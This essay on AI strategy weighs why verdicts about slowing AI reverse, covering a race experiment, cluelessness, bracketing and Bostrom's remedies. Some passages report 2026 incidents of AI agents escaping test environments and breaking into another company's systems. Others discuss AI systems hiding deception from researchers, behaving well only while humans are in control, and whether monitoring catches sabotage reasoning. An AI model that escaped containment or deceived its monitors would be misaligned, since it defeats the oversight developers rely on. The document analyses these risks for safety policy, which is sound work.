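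The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players have just chosen Safe, being one step ahead lowers a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 56 per cent to about 49, and being one step behind raises it to about 63. This effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again, perhaps because reckless players tend to get ahead.

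The rules may also encourage recklessness in anyone who is losing. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer the setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe, whereas a company that is losing the AI race can still cause a disaster.

The experiment gives some support to the assumption in race models that people respond to what their rivals do. It can't show whether any policy would calm a race, because every pair competed under the same rules. The researchers suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown, and a trial of one of these could provide direct evidence on a disputed policy. The trial might take months if the team recruited quickly.

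### What the 2026 incidents changed

Real incidents can change behaviour much sooner than experiments can. By mid-August, about five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), OpenAI named the attack as one of two developments behind the decision.

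It is harder to tell whether the incident changed anyone's verdict. Amodei is the best case to check because he published his views shortly before and after it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 he had feared that laws written too early would miss the real dangers, so he had supported rules that only made companies disclose their safety tests. He now wanted mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane, because he said the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had made the risks undeniable.

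His view of outside testing had therefore changed before the July break-in. The rules for developers he listed in June covered testing, security and incident reporting, but not the pace of training. In September he called for a slower pace and cited the break-in as one of his reasons. So the break-in probably contributed to his change of mind about pace, though he still rejected a halt at the end of November.

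OpenAI's change on outside evaluation is harder to interpret. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the decision to political pressure. OpenAI had promised independent assessments in the White House Accord, and California had just sued it over 80 alleged incidents of lost control. A company under that much pressure might sign even if it had not learned that evaluators make AI safer.

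Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thought they fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will embed a team of six for four months and publish two reports. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The reports are unlikely to appear before about March 2027, eight months after the break-in. If the estimated four-month doubling time holds, AI systems will by then handle tasks four times as long as they could at the time of the break-in.

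The incidents also provide the wrong kind of evidence for deciding whether to slow down alone. In the earlier example, the leader had a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the rival 40, and with a lead of anywhere from zero to twelve months, a four-month slowdown raised the overall risk by four points. Suppose an incident shows that every company's systems are more dangerous than people thought, and the figures become 30 and 50. Slowing down still raises the risk by four points, from 30 to 34, because the gap between the leader and the rival is still 20 points. If the incident reveals a problem only at the leader, and the figures become 30 and 40, slowing down barely raises the risk.

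Whether a slowdown helps also depends on how much each month of preparation lowers the leader's risk. In the case with 30 and 50, the slowdown breaks even if that reduction is 2.5 points instead of one. Amodei's September argument that researchers could now use extra time well is about the size of this reduction, which a break-in doesn't measure.

Many incidents could be more informative than one, because AI strategists lack repeated cases most. Investigators could compare how often agents escape with and without a safeguard, if they also knew how many runs had gone smoothly. The 80 incidents in California's lawsuit could be a start, although a plaintiff has reason to include doubtful cases.

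### Why safety is hard to measure

Karnofsky wished that AI safety could be like car safety, where engineers crash a test car, fix what broke and try again. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a late 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he gave four reasons why it wasn't.

He called one obstacle the lab mice problem. The AI systems of the time were too weak to deceive or manipulate people in the ways that worried him, so studying them was like studying human medicine only on mice. This obstacle is much smaller now that agents have broken into another company's systems.

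He named another problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his doping. If researchers train an AI system to stop deceiving them and then see less deception, the system may have become more honest or just better at hiding it. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. If a system behaves well in 3,000 tests, the usual statistical rule puts its rate of misbehaviour below about one in 1,000, but only in conditions that the system can't tell apart from the tests.

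Karnofsky hoped that researchers would learn to read a model's internal workings. Goodfire will try this during OpenAI's training runs, and Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt at sabotage. If these methods work, waiting will have helped here too.

The remaining two reasons look much more durable. The first is that AI systems might behave well only while humans are in control, as King Lear's daughters flatter him until he gives up his kingdom. Karnofsky compared this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which limited their emissions only during official tests and emitted up to 40 times as much on the road. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by testing cars on real roads, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to seize power. The second reason, the problem of first contact, is that people have never met anything far more capable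 than themselves and can't study it beforehand.

These obstacles make it harder to judge strategies as well as individual models. In Gan's model, whether delay helps or harms depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and nobody can estimate that without some way of measuring safety. Researchers may also be tempted to rely on whatever they can measure. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the EA Forum, compares AI benchmarks to the casualty counts and flight statistics that McNamara's analysts used to manage the Vietnam War, and notes that those figures improved while the United States was losing.

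The essay also compares shaping history to poker, where it takes roughly a hundred thousand hands to tell skill from luck, but in history we get only one. The comparison is too pessimistic about smaller questions, such as whether a safeguard stops agents from escaping, because researchers can test those many times. It seems right for the question of whether the whole transition is going well.

### Could AI do the research faster?

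If people can't study AI strategy quickly enough, AI might help them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends drawing up research agendas and experimental protocols now, so that a national or international project could hand them to automated researchers as soon as these are good enough. It also recommends firm limits on these systems' authority. Barnett and Scher similarly ask which research a government project should have ready for AI to do. Both works mainly concern making AI systems safe, which may be easier to automate than judging policies because researchers can run more of the experiments on computers.

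There have been small trials of AI on strategic questions. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni, the question about the urn of coins, which pressed DiGiovanni on whether unknown effects cancel out, carried the note "posted for Claude", so an AI model apparently wrote it. DiGiovanni replied that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, and that people can have reasons to doubt a symmetry without knowing of any particular asymmetry. The questioner accepted this and asked two sharper questions. AI can evidently help to clarify an argument, but nobody in the exchange changed sides.

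*The Learning Trap*, an entry in the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, replaces some of the appeals to intuition with a simulation. The simulation compares how agents with precise probabilities and agents with imprecise ones fare, and other people can change its assumptions and run it again. But the result depends on the simulated world, and if DiGiovanni is right, no programmer understands the far future in enough detail to simulate it realistically.

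Even very capable AI might not help evidence keep up with AI development, because it would speed up that development too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-year study consists of one year of analysis and writing and one year of waiting for companies, voters or experimental subjects to act. AI that does the analysis and writing ten times as fast shortens the study to about 13 months. If the length of task that AI can complete still doubles every four months, that length grows about tenfold during the study, instead of 64-fold over the original two years. But if AI's help also halves the doubling time to two months, the length grows almost a hundredfold during the shorter study, which leaves the study further behind than if AI had not helped at all.

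*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, where automated research compresses years of advances into months or less. Strategy research, including the parts that require waiting, would then have to speed up just as much.

#### Simulated societies

Simulating many societies, as Ngo's critic suggested, could remove the wait for evidence. Ngo's reply that a good theory should come first is too strong as a general rule. Some of the best weather forecasts now come from programs that learned from decades of weather records, without being given the equations of physics. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing might imitate companies and governments in the same way.

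But the weather programs learned from thousands of days, and forecasters check them again every morning. Nobody could repeatedly check whether a simulated government behaves like a real one during the arrival of advanced AI. With so little data, a simulation would need a theory after all.

Even the small laboratory race was hard to model. The game had two players, two choices and written rules, yet the original model mispredicted what people would do, partly because many began with Unsafe and then responded to their opponents. The researchers had to add a strategy that behaves this way, and the version that fits best assumes that people copy successful strategies only weakly. A simulation of the United States and China could go wrong in far more ways, and nobody could run the real event several hundred times to correct it.

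DiGiovanni is undecided about whether sufficiently advanced AI could escape cluelessness. One of his worries is that there may be no single correct set of starting probabilities, in which case even a more intelligent AI would face the same arbitrary choice as a person. But he was speaking of people who care about the total welfare of the far future. Someone who only wants to know whether a pause would lower the risk of disaster in the next ten years has an easier problem, and AI could help by finding data, checking models and running experiments sooner.

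### Does the subject become easier to study?

As advanced AI gets closer, researchers can study real systems instead of speculating. In 2022 they had to guess how an AI agent might escape its test environment, and in 2026 they could read the records of agents that had done it. DiGiovanni himself guesses that people are getting slightly better at predicting the long term for this reason. If people learn fastest near the event, slow early progress is weak evidence about how much they will know when they have to decide.

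Strategists may also be losing the power to act on what they learn. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. To illustrate, suppose a strategist has a 50 per cent chance of backing the right side of a dispute today, and that chance rises by ten percentage points a year. The strategist's influence starts at 100 units and falls by 20 a year. Backing the wrong side does as much harm as backing the right side does good.

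| Year of decision | Chance of being right | Influence left | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 80 | 16 |
| 2 | 70% | 60 | 24 |
| 3 | 80% | 40 | 24 |
| 4 | 90% | 20 | 16 |

The best time to decide is between the second and third years, when the strategist is still wrong about a quarter of the time. If influence falls by 40 a year instead, the best time in the table is the first year, when the strategist is wrong four times in ten. A better answer would be available by the fourth year, but the strategist would have no influence left by then. Evidence that could in principle prevent reversals could therefore arrive too late to do so.

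Influence didn't seem to fall in 2026. Visible danger made companies and politicians more willing to act, and by June Amodei saw policymakers becoming more open to regulation. But he worried that their early steps were at least a year behind the technology, or at least three doublings at the estimated rate of one every four months. He noted that Congress can take several years to pass a law.

So far, the evidence has mostly been late by months rather than decades. Developers can learn within months whether a safeguard contains their current agents, and they can apply the answer to the next model if it isn't too different. But researchers may get no good evidence about how a rival government would respond to a pause until somebody tries one. With automated AI research, even the quick answers might come too late, because a safeguard could be several generations out of date before anyone had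 finished testing it.

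## What each explanation recommends doing

Strategists who expect evidence about a measure to arrive a few months late can act now or wait for it. Waiting makes sense if the delay does little harm and the evidence will still apply when the measure takes effect. People who attribute reversals to the field's youth are more confident that the evidence will still apply than people who attribute them to the structure of technology races.

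### When waiting pays

Suppose a measure has a 55 per cent chance of working and gaining 10 units, and a 45 per cent chance of backfiring and losing 10. Adopting it now is worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10, or 1 unit on average. Strategists who first find out whether it works will adopt it only if it does, so they gain 10 units 55 per cent of the time and lose nothing otherwise, an average of 5.5. They should therefore wait if the delay loses them less than 4.5 units.

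Now suppose that conditions may change before the measure takes effect. If a rival catches up, for example, a measure that would have worked may backfire, or one that would have backfired may work. Let *f* be the chance of such a flip.

Strategists who act after learning that the measure works today gain 10 with probability 1 − *f* and lose 10 with probability *f*, which averages 10(1 − 2*f*). They get this good news 55 per cent of the time and otherwise do nothing, so waiting to find out is worth 5.5(1 − 2*f*). If they act now instead, the possible flip means the measure works in the end with probability 0.55(1 − *f*) + 0.45*f*, and acting is worth 1 − 2*f*. Waiting is therefore worth 4.5(1 − 2*f*) more than acting now.

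| Chance of a flip | Act now | Learn the sign once, then decide | Gain from waiting | Keep watching, and start or stop freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

If delay loses 3 units, someone who expects no flips should wait, while someone who puts the chance of a flip at 0.3 should act now. If it loses 1 unit, both should wait, and if it loses 5, both should act. So believing that races keep changing the sign is a reason to be less patient, and also a reason to keep watching. At a flip chance of 0.3, strategists who can follow the sign until the measure takes effect, and can start or stop freely, get 5.2 instead of 2.2.

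A single study is useless when conditions change unpredictably. If conditions were certain to flip, strategists would do the opposite of what the study found to work.

The disagreement also disappears if delay shrinks the measure's effect by a percentage instead of causing a fixed loss, because flips reduce the value of acting now and of learning first in the same proportion. Learning first is then better for any chance of a flip below one half, as long as more than about 18 per cent of the effect remains after the delay.

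### Research, triggers and carrying on

People who attribute reversals to the field's youth should fund research and wait when delay does little harm. In *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, Brinkman and colleagues add that people have more reason to think hard about their impact when the field has no paradigm to guide them. Experts can often explain why a particular project is unlikely to help, even when they can't say what would. Research can be worth doing even if it is sometimes wrong. In the example without flips, a study that gets the sign wrong 20 per cent of the time is still worth 3.5 units, against 1 for acting now. It becomes worthless only when it is wrong 45 per cent of the time.

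If conditions determine whether a strategy helps or hurts, strategists should measure those conditions and write down in advance what they will do at each value. A leader considering a four-month slowdown might start when outside evaluators put its lead above eight months and stop if the lead drops below five. The gap between the two numbers keeps small errors in the estimate from switching the policy on and off. Anthropic's 2026 condition for pausing, a significant lead, is a vague trigger of this kind. Exits are harder to arrange than triggers, since a company can restart a paused training run but can't take back published model weights.

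Strategists who can't predict their rivals can also look for measures that don't depend on what those rivals do. Karnofsky gave an example in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. Suppose ten companies have similarly capable models and three of them make their weights impossible to steal. A hostile state will steal from one of the other seven, so securing weights achieves little until nearly all ten companies do it. But if saboteurs have planted secret loyalties in seven companies' models, three companies with sound models are very valuable. Protection against sabotage therefore does some good even if most rivals neglect it. Karnofsky accepted that it might backfire, since the fear of sabotage could be what stops two countries from racing.

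Anyone who agrees with West that reversals have become rare should mostly carry on. If the measure has a 90 per cent chance of working, acting now is worth 8 and first finding out whether it helps or harms is worth 9, so waiting is better only if the delay loses less than 1.

### When nobody can learn the sign

Cluelessness alone isn't a reason to give up. Suppose the chance of success could be anywhere from 45 to 60 per cent, so that the expected value of acting now could be positive or negative. Learning which it is before acting has an expected value between 4.5 and 6, which is better than acting now or doing nothing at every probability in that range. The advice changes only if no study can find the answer, or if the study itself has distant effects that nobody can weigh. In either case, a clueless person should suspend judgement about the total consequences and choose on other grounds.

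*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a person set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Its example is a choice between donating to a charity that supplies malaria nets and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child whose life they save, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future people lose 100 if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. Suppose the chance of running out is 30 per cent after the wish donation and anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent after the malaria donation, which affects population growth.

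If we count everyone, the wish donation is worth 6 and the malaria donation is worth anywhere from −60 to +30, so neither is better. If we count only the two children, the malaria donation is better by 10 to 1. A donor who brackets future people therefore pays for the nets.

The paper starts this range at 30 per cent rather than 20, and the difference matters. With a range of 30 to 80 per cent, the malaria donation is never better for future people than the wish donation, so the donor is no longer clueless about them. The malaria donation is still better for the two children together, but the wish donation is now better for the wish child and future people together. Adding future people to the first group, or the malaria child to the second, would make the donor clueless again, so bracketing gives no answer. Bracketing can therefore be as sensitive to the edges of a vague range as the strict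 rule it is meant to supplement.

Kollin and colleagues prefer to look for the largest groups of people for whom a comparison is possible. Setting people aside one at a time is simpler, but it can favour an option that does worse whatever happens. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) has since returned to the simpler method. Both methods can also rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next, though the paper gives a rule for sequences of choices that stops anyone from exploiting this.

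Bracketing matters a lot for people who work on AI for the sake of the far future. Kollin and colleagues conclude that it favours helping people and animals in the near term. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the idea, expected that this would make it hard to show that work on AI risk does more good for the money than the best animal welfare work. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper with Kollin, gives bracketing's conclusions less weight than those of an ordinary expected-value calculation because he still cares about the effects that bracketing sets aside.

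People can also stay in AI and choose a nearer goal, such as the survival of everyone now alive, but leaving out the far future can reverse their conclusion about whether to delay AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the population. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay saves existing lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations should accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

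In 2014 Bostrom thought it would probably be better if AI came a little more slowly. He has since written about timing from the viewpoint of people now alive and, according to Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead*, came out mostly in favour of speed. Haggstrom finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Bostrom's six remedies

Bostrom ended his 2014 talk with six things that people might "do a little bit of" if they suspect that crucial considerations remain undiscovered. The value of these six things depends on why conclusions about AI strategy reverse.

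| Remedy | Young field | Conditional sign | No attainable sign | Rare reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hasty, irrevocable acts | Yes | Yes, but inaction can be irrevocable too | Only if somebody will later know more | Yes, if it is cheap |
| Pay for more analysis | Yes | Until the rule is known, then measure | Only if it could succeed | Little left to find |
| Shift less on each new argument | Much less | Less for arguments, not for measured changes | No estimate to shift | Slightly less |
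| Give several moral theories a say | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Favour nearer goals | For now | Helps little, since the race is near | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Build the capacity to deliberate | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Less urgent |

Only the fourth remedy works the same way whichever explanation is right, because it deals with doubt about values. Bostrom imagined a parliament where each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Suppose 60 delegates care about total welfare for all time, 25 about people now alive, and 15 about honesty and keeping promises. If the 60 can't tell whether a public warning about AI helps or harms, the other 40 can still decide, and the 15 will insist that it be truthful. This gives a person something to act on, though it doesn't settle whether the warning helps or harms overall.

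Shifting less on each argument also remains sensible in most cases, but how much less depends on how often later arguments overturn earlier ones. Suppose a strategist values a measure at +10 and then meets an argument that it is really worth −10. If later arguments overturn 40 per cent of such arguments and restore the old value, the new estimate should be 0.6 × −10 + 0.4 × 10, or −2. If they overturn only 5 per cent, it should be −9. The estimate turns negative either way, so shifting less mainly affects how much the strategist should stake on the new view. When a verdict changes because somebody has measured a rival catching up, the only reason to shift less is that the measurement might be wrong.

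Avoiding irrevocable acts can itself cause permanent losses, since a leader who waits may never regain the lead. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that keeping options open is a poor guide in politics, because someone who gives a government a new power doesn't know who will hold office or how they will use it. A plan that aims at reversibility may also change a great deal. An interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce describes a slowdown meant to keep the arrival of advanced AI reversible, yet only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, which seems hard for a country to undo quickly.

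### Whether better deliberation is exempt

Bostrom's last remedy has the best case for avoiding the whole problem. If people today don't know what to do, they can try to help a later, wiser civilisation decide better. He thought this should mean less emphasis on gaining powers and more on the tendency to use them well. He called this general direction robustly desirable, but conceded that a crucial consideration could show that even this was a mistake.

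The growth of effective altruism is an uncomfortable precedent. It was partly an attempt to build this sort of capacity, and of the signposts on Bostrom's list, it has held up worst. DiGiovanni has more general doubts about capacity-building. He distinguishes kinds that leave a large footprint, such as building movements and gaining influence over governments, from quieter kinds, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively.

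Large-footprint work can attract the wrong people or help one side win a race by neglecting safety. Quieter work has side effects too. If someone saves money for later, others may copy them and fail to fund something urgent. A research project may draw its author's attention to an idea that leads them to do something worse.

DiGiovanni accepts that wiser successors might find better actions, but asks whether this benefit outweighs everything else that capacity-building changes. Suppose capacity-building raises their chance of choosing correctly from 55 to 65 per cent in a decision where the right choice gains 10 units and the wrong one loses 10. That improvement is worth 2 units on average. If capacity-building also has some chance of causing a loss of 20 units, it breaks even when that chance is 10 per cent. Anyone who can say only that the chance is between 5 and 15 per cent gets a total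 between −1 and +1, and so again can't tell whether capacity-building does more good than harm.

Supporters can reply that successors will be able to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet, so unawareness is itself a reason to prefer building capacity. They can also argue that an altruist in 1800 could not have foreseen AI, but would probably have done well to promote peace and careful thought. DiGiovanni replies to the first point that side effects may still matter more. On the second, he thinks familiar social and economic forces explain why peace and reflection helped people over two centuries, and that those forces give little evidence about a civilisation spread through space. Even over those two centuries, animals fared badly, because the stable and prosperous societies that followed built factory farms.

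So building capacity isn't exempt. It still looks like a good bet for someone concerned with the next few decades, particularly in forms such as keeping written records of forecasts and checking them, which have small side effects and improve a skill that people can test. But if the goal is to improve the total welfare of the far future, its supporters haven't answered DiGiovanni's doubt about the side effects.

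### Karnofsky's near-even odds

Karnofsky works on AI even though he gives himself only near-even odds of helping. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, asked whether people could now be 60 per cent confident that a well-defined AI project helps. Karnofsky thought the odds for the long-run future were "worse than 51/49", and said that the more people learn, "the more it's going to be like 50+ε%", where ε is a tiny number. He expects people always to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* paraphrases this as a 49 per cent chance that he is making things worse, but he didn't give that figure, and Wiblin's question had grouped neutral results with harmful ones.

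He and Wiblin discussed how a technique for detecting deception in AI could draw researchers away from a better one, give companies a false sense of security, or help a small group control AI and seize power.

His main reason for working on AI anyway is the stakes. The odds may be only 51 to 49, he said, but they apply to "maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". To use invented numbers, a 51 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 units and a 49 per cent chance of losing them is worth 20 on average, while a 60–40 bet with 50 units at stake is worth only 10. But if the 51 per cent falls to 50.1, the larger bet is worth only 2. The argument therefore depends on ε not becoming too small, and he expects it to keep shrinking. DiGiovanni would also ask why the figure is 51 and not 49, since with a range of 49 to 52 per cent the bet could be worth anything from −20 to +40.

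Karnofsky was more optimistic about the field as a whole. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would have only a 51 per cent chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the chance was probably higher, because noise falls as the number of projects grows. If 1,000 projects of equal size each have an independent 51 per cent chance of helping, the chance that more of them help than harm is about 73 per cent. For 10,000 projects it is about 98 per cent.

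The projects may well not be independent, though, because one crucial consideration can reverse many of them at once. If they all rely on the belief that safer AI makes a race less dangerous, but it actually makes companies race harder, adding more projects makes the same mistake bigger.

Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important cause, but that doubt about whether the work helps or harms keeps it from being many times better than the others. He wouldn't want somebody to give up an excellent opportunity in global poverty or farm animal welfare for mediocre work on AI. His usual career advice is to list the options that seem about equally good and pick the one that suits you best. He also has a personal interest in the answer, because he works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in the company, where his wife is president and a co-founder.

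### How people with opposite verdicts can work side by side

Two groups acting on near-even odds may spend their time undoing each other's work. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but that in AI, some coalition is working against whatever a person tries to do. People who fear an AI takeover tend to want a few tightly controlled projects, while those who fear a takeover by a small group of humans want AI's power spread widely. Most policies shift the balance toward one of these goals.

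Maas says groups with different strategies shouldn't wreck one another's work. He calls this condition strategic coherence and distinguishes it from clarity and consensus. Two groups with detailed, opposite plans have clarity but not consensus, and they have coherence only if they don't wreck each other's work. Maas thinks a range of clear strategies may even be better than one shared strategy. If the shared strategy turned out to do harm, nobody would be working on an alternative.

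Suppose one group values a pause at +10 and another at −10, and each has a million pounds. If both lobbied, their campaigns would roughly cancel, whereas both would gain if they spent the money on measuring the size of the lead or protecting models from sabotage. But each would gain even more by lobbying while the other didn't, so each needs to be able to see how the other spends its money.

Groups that disagree because their estimates differ can agree to the same conditional rule. If one thinks the leader is ten months ahead and the other thinks two, both can support a slowdown that starts only when the measured lead passes eight months, because each expects the measurement to confirm its own estimate. The rule won't help when the groups fear different things, because a long lead may simply alarm people who mainly fear a human takeover.

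Those groups can still agree on how to treat steps that nobody can undo. One group can lobby next year to end a pause that the other lobbied for, but it can't make a model's weights secret again once the other has published them.
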